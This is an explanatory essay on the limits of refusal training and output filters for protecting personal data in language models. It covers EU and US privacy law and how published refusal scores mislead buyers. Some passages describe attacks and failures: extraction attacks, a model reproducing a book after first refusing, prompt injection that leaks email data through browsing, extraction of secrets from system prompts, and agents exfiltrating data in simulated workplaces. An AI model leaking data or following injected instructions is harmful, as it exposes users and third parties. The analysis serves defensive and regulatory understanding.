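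Near copies can be far more common than exact ones. In the tests for the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the models produced roughly 24 times as many approximate copies of 50-token passages as exact ones. A filter that blocked only complete 50-token matches would have missed most of the copies.

A company can make the filter stricter by blocking shorter matches. If a copy differs from a 50-token passage in five tokens, the other 45 tokens form at most six unbroken runs, so at least one run has eight or more tokens. A filter that blocks every eight-token match would catch all such copies. But eight tokens is about six words, so the filter would also block stock phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact me" whenever they appear in the protected text.

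Personal details are hard to filter because they are short. A phone number can pass a filter that looks for eight matching tokens, and a filter that blocks the exact text "555-6789" will miss "555 6789". Blocking everything that looks like a phone number would also stop users from getting the number of a restaurant or a crisis line. Text matching also misses paraphrases, such as "treated for depression" where the patient's file says "major depressive disorder".

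Filters are most useful when a company has to act quickly. It can block a leaked phone number on the day someone reports it, whereas retraining a large model may take months. The filter has to recognize the number in every form the model might write it, for as long as the company uses that model.

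## How data protection law treats refusals and filters

A filter can block a phone number from a model's output, but the number is still in the model's weights. Whether this is a problem under data protection law depends largely on whether weights can count as personal data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of personal data, which includes storage. If a model contains the Enron employee's email address, a company that keeps the model on its servers is processing that address, even if the model refuses every request for it. The company needs a legal basis for doing so, must keep the model secure, and must respond if the employee asks for a copy of the data or for its deletion. If the model doesn't contain the address, the GDPR still applies to the training files and to personal data that users enter or receive, but not to the weights.

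### The EU test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion guides national regulators when they assess a particular model but does not bind courts.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers that models designed to provide information about people in their training data, such as a model that imitates one person's voice, are never anonymous. Models without that purpose may still have "absorbed" personal data into their parameters in mathematical form. The EDPB therefore rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous and left regulators to judge each case.

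For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it has to be "insignificant", both by direct extraction and through queries. One way to write the test is

dᵢ ≤ τ and qᵢ ≤ τ, for every person i in the training data

Here dᵢ is the likelihood that someone extracts person i's data directly from the model, qᵢ is the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident, and τ is the highest likelihood that still counts as insignificant. The EDPB gives no number for τ.

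The test applies to each person, so a good average isn't enough. A model trained on data about a million people fails the test if it reliably reveals the phone numbers of 1,000 of them, even if it reveals nothing about the other 999,000.

Refusal training can lower qᵢ, the risk of extraction through queries, but it may do little about dᵢ, the risk of direct extraction, since someone who has the weights can read the model's probabilities or train the refusals away. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) likewise says that measures affecting a model's outputs might make it harder to obtain data through queries but may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. Regulators should consider direct access to the model whatever other measures a company has taken.

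Even when outsiders cannot reach a model's weights, regulators have to consider what the company itself could extract and what would happen if the model reached other people unintentionally. Restricted access still matters somewhat, because the EDPB allows different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

The test covers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which the EDPB cites, recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, so it would be hard to dismiss as unrealistic. By contrast, extracting some of the book passages that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized would take more than 30,000 years of repeating one prompt. A model could therefore hold memorized personal data and still be legally anonymous, provided that nobody could realistically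 extract the data by any route.

A model can also fail the test without disclosing any text. The EDPB applies criteria from older EU guidance to models: whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. It names membership inference as one way to infer information from a model in realistic scenarios. The HIV clinic's model could fail for this reason even if it refused every question about patients.

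Companies will usually want to support a claim of anonymity with attack tests. Under the opinion, passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covers. For example, the ordinary test of gpt-3.5-turbo did not reveal that a later attack would work.

A company that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB lists the documents a regulator should ideally find, including the measures the company took for each source of data and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the regulator cannot confirm that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A high refusal rate would be relevant to this assessment, but it provides little information about whether personal data can be extracted directly from the model.

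Whether a model is anonymous can matter a great deal to companies that later use it. If a developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it as long as this involves no personal data, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should check whether the developer processed that data lawfully.

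### When a system can fall outside the GDPR

The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure for companies. Under the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the use of an AI system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model it is built on contains personal data.

Suppose a software company hosts a model that has memorized some people's phone numbers, and sells a travel agency access to a chatbot based on it. The software company masks phone numbers in the answers, limits how many requests each user can make, and keeps the weights private. If it can show that, with these measures, the likelihood of extracting personal data through the chatbot is insignificant, the travel agency may be able to use the chatbot without processing the personal data in the model. The software company still holds a model that contains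 personal data, so it still has duties under the GDPR. Any customer details the agency enters are also personal data.

When a provider's claim of anonymity depends on safeguards around a model that is not itself anonymous, even a malicious user must be unable to reach or recover the model by any reasonably likely means. This would seem to exclude models that customers download. The provider must also attack its own system and document the results. The CNIL expects such tests in all these cases, and in most cases when a company claims that the model itself is anonymous. Restricting access does not guarantee anonymity, and contract terms that forbid misuse can only supplement technical measures.

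Trained refusals can help a system pass these tests, because the tests measure what the whole system discloses, but they are unlikely to be enough. The CNIL includes attacks that succeed only some of the time, and a model that usually refuses can still comply when someone keeps asking.

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital pretrains a model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports that use substitutes for details that directly identify patients. Simple questions are enough to extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there if it assumes the medical data is just as easy to extract. To treat the medical data as better protected, it has to run harder attacks and measure how well they work.

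A model can lose its anonymous status without changing, because attacks improve. The CNIL therefore advises providers to recheck their analysis regularly. If someone does extract personal data, the provider should prevent further use of the flaw and work out whether a data breach has occurred. It has to notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. The provider is not necessarily at fault, for instance if it tested the model properly and the extraction relied on a new technique it could not have foreseen. In serious cases, the CNIL may still require the provider to retrain or remove the model.

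This approach fits how leaks happen, because the same weights can be far more exposed in one product than in another. Its weakness is that the travel agency has to rely on its supplier's tests. The CNIL recommends that suppliers give customers enough documentation to verify the claim, but few travel agencies employ anyone who could judge whether the tests were hard enough.

### When someone asks for deletion

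According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the right to have personal data deleted applies to both training files and models that contain such data. The CNIL adds that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

Suppose the former Enron employee asks a developer to delete their email address. The developer can search the training files for it, but the CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorized about one person. It recommends querying the model with carefully selected prompts. The employee can help by supplying prompts that seem to reveal the address, or a copy of the page where it originally appeared.

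If the developer finds nothing but cannot rule out memorization, it should tell the employee that the model may have memorized the data. Replying that the chatbot refused to give the address would be far from enough.

The tests can also produce false alarms, because the model might guess the address or the surrounding system might find it through a web search or in a connected document. If another company added the collection containing that document to the system, the employee has to send the request to that company.

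The right to deletion is not absolute, even when the model has clearly memorized the data. A developer can weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosing it against the cost of removing the data. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that correctly describes the roles of public figures. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, a person discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of their claim when asked certain questions. The company must in principle offer a solution.

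The most effective solution is to delete the record from the training data and retrain the model. A developer can handle several requests in one retraining. It normally has a month to respond, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. If it cannot retrain in that time, it can filter the system's outputs until the next version is ready. If retraining would be disproportionate, the filter can stay in place instead.

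The CNIL recognizes that a filter deals with some effects of the model but leaves the data in it. It accepts filters only if the developer shows that they are effective and robust, meaning that people cannot get around them. Few filters would qualify if regulators took this literally, since a phone number in a different format can get past a filter. The CNIL also considers that the most robust measures apply to the system instead of the model, which is a reason not to rely on trained refusals alone.

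The CNIL prefers general rules to a blocklist of people who have asked for deletion. For example, software could detect and mask personal details in any answer that is not supposed to contain them. A blocklist treats the people on it differently from everyone else, which can make membership inference easier. A developer who has no alternative to a blocklist should keep it secure and assess how much it adds to that risk.

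The CNIL describes research on unlearning as promising but does not include it among the two main techniques it identifies. It warns that, as methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

Deletion also has to cover copies of the model. The developer should supply customers with the updated version and can require them by contract to use it. The developer can encourage others who hold an older version to delete it, but will have difficulty enforcing this once thousands of strangers have downloaded an open model.

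### Whether a model is like a database

Some lawyers and regulators deny that a model can contain personal data. In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. On this view, models hold fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, so storing a model does not count as processing personal data. People could still make requests about a system's inputs and outputs, but they could not demand deletion from the model itself.

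The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research center, makes a related argument in *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026). A database holds records that someone can look up, whereas a model's parameters encode the probabilities of sequences of tokens. Models rarely reproduce training text word for word, and when they do, the text usually appeared repeatedly in the training data and the prompt is often contrived. What seems to be personal data in an answer may be invented or may come from a document the user supplied. ICLE concludes that the law should focus on what systems disclose.

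Parts of this are right. Nobody can look up a name in a model's weights, and repetition makes memorization much more likely. Many apparent leaks of email addresses may be guesses, as Luo and colleagues argue.

However, a model can contain information even if it does not store it in readable form. A compressed file contains no readable phone numbers, but software can restore them. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Unlike a compressed file, a model can restore only some of what went into it, and not reliably. This is a good reason to judge models individually, but not to exempt all of them.

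ICLE defines memorization as an event in which a model reproduces training text. By that definition, refusal training would reduce memorization even if it removed nothing from the weights. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to continue the Harry Potter book, then reproduced nearly all of it. Its weights did not change in between, so they must have held the text while the model was refusing.

Some of ICLE's figures also make extraction look rarer than it is. For an early attack on GPT-2, ICLE divides 604 confirmed passages by more than 600,000 outputs to get a rate of about 0.1 percent. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, which they had selected as promising, so the rate among the others is unknown. ICLE also puts the rate for chat models under attack at well below 1 percent of their output, but in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT it was about 3 percent, 150 times the ordinary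 rate of 0.02 percent.

Even a low rate can involve many people. ICLE cites tests of open models in which between 0.03 and 1.4 percent of the output was recoverable training text. The same tests recovered hundreds of thousands of different passages or more from several of those models. ICLE also notes that models disproportionately memorize addresses and phone numbers, which are among the details refusal training is supposed to protect.

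In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court considered a similar question in copyright law, in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying, even though the weights represent the words only as numbers. The ruling was subject to appeal. Copyright and data protection law use different tests, so the ruling does not establish that weights are personal data, but it weakens the argument that a statistical model cannot contain a particular text.

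### Disclosure in US law and capability in California's

ICLE's position is stronger under US federal law, where privacy statutes cover particular kinds of organizations and mostly concern how they disclose, use or safeguard information. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, applies to health providers, insurers and businesses that handle records for them. A hospital could violate HIPAA by using a chatbot that discloses a patient's diagnosis, but the law normally wouldn't cover a developer who trains a general model on web pages that mention illnesses. Under such rules, a reliable refusal can matter legally because it may prevent the disclosure that would create liability.

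California has a broader privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. ICLE reads it as regulating business practices and outputs, and notes that it does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, makes this reading less certain. Since January 2025, the law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

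The amendment refers to what a system is capable of, without setting a minimum likelihood. On a literal reading, a chatbot that gives out someone's address once in 1,000 requests is capable of outputting it, so training it to refuse more often would not take it outside the law's scope. The EU test is less strict because it disregards means that nobody is reasonably likely to use. But the amendment refers to systems and does not mention weights, so a filter that blocked the address in every case might take the product that includes it outside the law's scope, even if the model underneath still contained the address.

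California's law is also narrower than the GDPR because, as ICLE points out, it excludes certain publicly available information. An email address from a public web page may therefore fall outside the law even if a chatbot gives it to anyone who asks.

### The EU's proposed exception for sensitive data

The EU is considering a change that would give filters a more formal role. The GDPR prohibits companies from processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception applies. A large collection of web pages inevitably includes some sensitive data, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of this rule would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

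In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Companies would first have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data, and then erase any they found anyway. If erasing it would take disproportionate effort, they could instead protect it and keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. In those cases, the proposal would accept a filter in place of deletion.

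The number of such cases would depend on the wording, which changed as member states negotiated in the Council of the EU. The introductory text of a June 2026 draft, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), allows the alternative if removal is technically impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate effort", for instance because the company would have to re-engineer the model. The company would have to document its assessment and monitor whether the protection worked. Removing a memorized record from a large model usually means retraining it, so the alternative could easily become the normal response.

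The June draft also recognizes that AI models can retain personal data, and it refers to sensitive data "memorised" in them. That is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg regulator's position. The exception would cover only sensitive data that remains unintentionally in training data or models. It would not cover what people tell a system while using it, so a company could not rely on it for an illness recorded in a chatbot's stored memories.

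The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, the agreed text requires a company to delete any sensitive data it finds or, if that is technically impossible, to keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The article does not mention disproportionate effort as a ground for not deleting the data. The site may have simplified the rule, or the Council may have removed that ground, in which case a company could no longer justify a filter by the cost of retraining.

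Another part of the package would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. Companies often rely on this basis already, but its use for AI training is legally contested. The member states had removed the Commission's article on this from a draft by early June, and Denmark complained about the removal in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). The October text contains a new version of the article.

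The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the new article would let AI companies use personal data with almost no limits, because the safeguards the article mentions already apply to all processing. But according to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object.

Refusals and filters could affect that weighing. The factors to consider in the Council of the EU's June draft include measures that reduce the risk of a model repeating training data. A company with effective measures would have a better argument that it is allowed to use the data, even if the model still contains it.

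White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change. The EDPB's test for anonymous models relies on that definition, so the test would probably survive. None of the proposed changes to the GDPR is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council and the Commission could change any of the text.

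## How refusal rates mislead companies and users

Unlike a regulator, a company choosing a chatbot cannot demand the developer's records. It relies largely on what the developer publishes, as does a person deciding whether to tell the chatbot about an illness. Even accurate publications can mislead them, because readers can easily take "the model declines to share personal data" to mean "the data is safe".

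### What OpenAI says about refusals

OpenAI writes in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* that it trains its models "to decline when asked for private information about real people". It carefully describes the training without claiming that the models always decline or that they lack the information.

The heading above it is more ambiguous: "Our models are trained to avoid private or sensitive information." A reader could take this to mean that OpenAI keeps such information out of the training data. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from that data "wherever possible" but does not claim to remove them all. Its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that "some of our data may include personal information".

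OpenAI's overview of its privacy measures (2025) lists refusals alongside steps that change the training data. The company excludes websites that mainly collect personal information, removes duplicates, and uses software called Privacy Filter to mask personal details before training. People can also request "the removal of verifiable personal data from model outputs". Readers can easily miss that this removal applies only to outputs, and that the data can still be in the weights.

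According to the overview, OpenAI also does not "index or link data to individual identities" when it converts text into tokens. However, a model can learn the link between a name and an address from the text alone, as the models in the Enron test did when they produced people's real addresses from their names.

OpenAI's help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* misclassifies refusal training. It gives two examples of steps "to limit the processing of personal information during training". The first, excluding sources full of personal data, does limit what the model trains on. The second, training models not to answer requests for private information, happens after the model has already processed the data. A later version gives filtering and removing duplicates as the examples and adds refusal training in a separate sentence. That is more accurate, though the sentence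 still appears under a heading about protection "during training".

Companies have used similar arguments in copyright cases. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, leading AI companies have repeatedly told judges and regulators that their models hold no copies of their training text. The companies have also cited safety training and output filters as effective ways to stop models from reproducing it. These two claims need different evidence, because if a filter often blocks copied passages, the model must be able to produce them, even though users may rarely receive them.

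### What the published scores measure

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of requests that the model should not fulfill, including two categories about personal data. A second model checks each response against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of responses that pass. A model can presumably also pass by giving a helpful answer that leaves out the private details, so the score is not quite a refusal rate.

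OpenAI's recent models passed this test almost every time. The company considered the test too easy to reveal small improvements and planned to stop publishing the results. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly lower than its predecessor in one personal-data category and slightly higher in the other, and OpenAI attributed both differences to chance.

A near-perfect score on such a test shows that the model handles the chosen requests well. The test does not include attempts to extract memorized records or infer whether someone's record was in the training data. A model can also recall more personal data while its refusal rate stays the same, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did after further training.

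A buyer looking for a newer score on personal data may not find one. The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers nine categories, including harassment, extremism and self-harm, but not personal data. OpenAI may test for it without reporting the result in that table.

The harassment results show how much a score depends on the choice of test. On deliberately difficult conversations, 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses failed. On conversations that resembled ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 percent of responses might violate the same policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that the first figure does not represent ordinary use and that the method behind the second is experimental. A report that cited only one figure could make the model look either unreliable or almost flawless.

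OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that is more relevant to a company's confidential data. OpenAI gave its models tasks in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It measured how often the models did something harmful, such as moving data somewhere it should not go (data exfiltration). OpenAI ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", which gives the model instructions on when to ask for the user's approval.

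| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The data exfiltration rate can exceed the overall rate, presumably because only some of the tasks tested for exfiltration. Astra did much better than the older model, but the confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's data exfiltration. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so 4.5 percent is not an estimate of the rate in an ordinary office. A company can still learn more from this test than from a refusal rate, because the test measures what happened to the data.

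The same card gives two very different impressions of how well Astra resists hidden instructions, or prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the results do not conflict, but a vendor that quotes only one figure would probably choose the first.

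### How a score becomes a safeguard on paper

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts. In its security questionnaire, the bank asks the vendor, "What technical measures prevent the disclosure of personal data?" The vendor, which built its product on another company's model, replies that the model refuses 99 percent of requests for personal data. In its risk assessment, the bank then names disclosure of customer data as a risk, lists "model refusals" as the safeguard, and rates the remaining risk as low.

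The vendor has left out which requests the developer tested and on which version of the model, though nobody has lied. The bank has also applied the result to the wrong data. The developer may have tested requests for strangers' home addresses, but the bank's customer records would reach the model through a retrieval system.

| Claim in the bank's assessment | What the refusal score shows | Evidence the bank needs |
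|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot see each other's records | The model may decline some requests for them | A test of the permission check with two customers' accounts |
| The model has not memorized personal data | Nothing | Extraction tests and details of how the developer filtered the training data |
| The vendor's staff cannot read customers' chats | Nothing | Access rules and a record of who has opened chats |
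| Deleted chats are gone | Nothing | Retention periods and a deletion test that includes backups |

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must cover everything the bank and its vendor do with the data, not only what the chatbot says. Mondaq's *Protecting Personal Data in the Age of AI*, a summary of guidance from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, warns against a "check-the-box approach" to these assessments. Ticking a box to record that the model refuses requests is an example of this approach.

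The bank also has to find out what the 99 percent measured before a leak happens. IAPP's *Transparency, good data and documentation* explains that the GDPR requires records from the time of a decision, so a justification written afterwards is not enough. Those records should include the model's version and the test date. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests, policies and graders change.

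Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, reviews a lot of this paperwork because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about 180 AI products, and examined thousands of pages of risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and other documents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal investigations. The supervision is meant to find serious risks before a product launches.

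Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72 percent of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency, which concerns what companies tell people about how their data is used. This does not mean that 72 percent of the products broke the law. Some companies kept information secret for reasons they considered legitimate, such as stopping criminals from learning how to evade fraud detection.

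One of the regulator's warnings applies to refusal scores, although the figure does not concern them. The regulator told companies that "no amount of post-processing transparency" replaces the duty to inform people before using their data. A refusal usually comes long after a company has collected the data, and the person does not learn from it what the company holds. A bank that describes its chatbot's refusals in a privacy notice still has to explain what happens to customers' messages.

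Companies can make a similar mistake with a system prompt, the instructions a product gives the model before a conversation. A developer might include a password there and tell the model to keep it secret. OpenAI tested whether a "malicious user" could extract a secret from GPT-5's system prompt. The GPT-5 system card reports that the non-reasoning version did worse than before on this group of tests. A year later, Astra did far better, resisting 99.99 percent of attempts to override such instructions. But at that rate an attacker would still succeed about once in 10,000 attempts, and one success is enough to obtain a password. The developer should keep the password in software that the model cannot read.

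### What a polite refusal does not cover

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a colleague's illness, and it replies that it cannot share private medical information. The person may conclude that the chatbot is discreet and go on to describe their own illness. But the refusal concerned only what the chatbot would tell that user, and the company running the chatbot now has the description in its chat logs.

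Employees and contractors may read what users submit to an AI model, and the model's refusals have no effect on what they see. King and Saade write that most users do not know that human workers, typically outside the United States, may view their submissions. They give no survey figures, so it is hard to judge how many users are unaware of this. They also note that some of these workers have reviewed deeply personal material, including private videos.

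The company may also use the description for training. In an earlier study, King, Saade and their colleagues found that six major US developers all trained on customers' chats by default. At least two major chatbots offered no way to opt out, and many of the six developers appeared to keep chats indefinitely. Training can also include uploaded files such as photographs, voice recordings and documents.

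ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. OpenAI also says it separates conversations from users' accounts and filters out identifying information before training on them. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but a filter can miss details that identify someone without naming them. If a later model memorizes those details, OpenAI would depend partly on refusals to keep them private.

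Police can also request chats. King and Saade compare chat logs to search histories, but suggest that people reveal far more to chatbots about their feelings and state of mind. Training a model to refuse a stranger's questions does not protect these logs from a legal demand, because the demand goes to the company that stores them.

In the summer of 2025, people discovered that search engines were showing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through links. The users had chosen a setting that made the chats public, but many people objected. OpenAI had the chats removed from search results and withdrew the feature. Around the same time, many users of Meta's AI app posted private conversations to a public feed by mistake because the app's design was unclear. Anyone could read the chats in both cases without asking a model for them, so better refusals would not have protected them.

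King and Saade blame the gap between how developers think people will use a product and what people expect from it. Their explanation seems right for both cases, which clearer screens and safer default settings might have prevented.

Some people even give chatbots personal data while trying to protect it. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Irish regulator saw markedly more people using AI tools to write complaints and requests for their data. The regulator advised them to be careful about what they entered. Someone complaining that an employer mishandled their medical file could easily paste part of that file into a chatbot.

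### When an agent reads other people's messages

With AI agents, these problems also affect people who have never used the product. An agent that manages someone's email can read messages from friends, patients or clients who do not know it exists. These people cannot change its settings and have no reason to look for an opt-out.

On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but they committed not to after talks with the regulator. The regulator considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR.

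Suppose a company trained a model on a friend's email about a miscarriage, then taught it to always refuse to discuss the friend's health. The company would still have used the email without the friend's knowledge, and the model might still have memorized it.

The commitments are useful, but they are about training and do not stop an agent from reading a friend's email, repeating it to someone else or storing it. The Data Protection Commission says it will check that the companies keep their commitments. It is still discussing the use of sensitive data, such as health information, with them and assessing other data protection problems with agents.

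### The case for refusal as one layer

A developer could reasonably object that nobody presents refusal as the only protection. Security engineers routinely combine imperfect measures so that one may work when another fails, and OpenAI's overview lists refusals among more than a dozen measures. King and Saade also support limits on what models output as a "supplementary line of defense". They consider it fairly easy to suppress Social Security numbers but much harder to suppress private information about mental health without also blocking harmless answers.

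The benefit of an extra layer depends on whether the layers fail in different situations. Suppose a model fails to refuse 2 percent of requests for a phone number, and an output filter misses 5 percent of the numbers it checks. If the failures are unrelated, the number gets out in 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent, of cases. But an unusual way of writing the number might get past both. In general,

Pr[both fail] ≤ min(Pr[refusal fails], Pr[filter fails])

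so the leak rate could be as high as 2 percent, 20 times the first estimate. A company therefore has to test the layers together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can greatly understate the risk.

GPT-5's system card describes a safeguard that can work even when the model fails to refuse. A malicious instruction in an email might tell the model to send private data to an attacker by opening a web address that contains the data. OpenAI therefore limited ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages after it had used a connected service such as email. Even if the model followed the instruction, it could not use the browser to contact the attacker's website. OpenAI added that it might change this approach as safety training and other measures improved. If it dropped the restriction and relied on training, protection would depend on the model refusing each time.

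It would also be unreasonable to demand proof that a bank's chatbot can never leak anything, because that would hold it to a stricter standard than the bank's other software. Banks use email and payment software that occasionally has serious flaws, and manage the risk with updates, monitoring and limits on access. The EU's test for an anonymous model allows an insignificant likelihood of extraction, and differential privacy allows a small one.

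Buyers can fairly demand an accurate claim. No refusal rate can support the claim "Our model protects your customers' data." A vendor could instead write, "In November, testers who had one customer's login and could reword their questions made 10,000 attempts to obtain other customers' records from this version of the product. Three succeeded." The vendor would be admitting to failures, but the bank would know what the testers tried and which version they tested. It could then ask how the three attempts got past the permission check.
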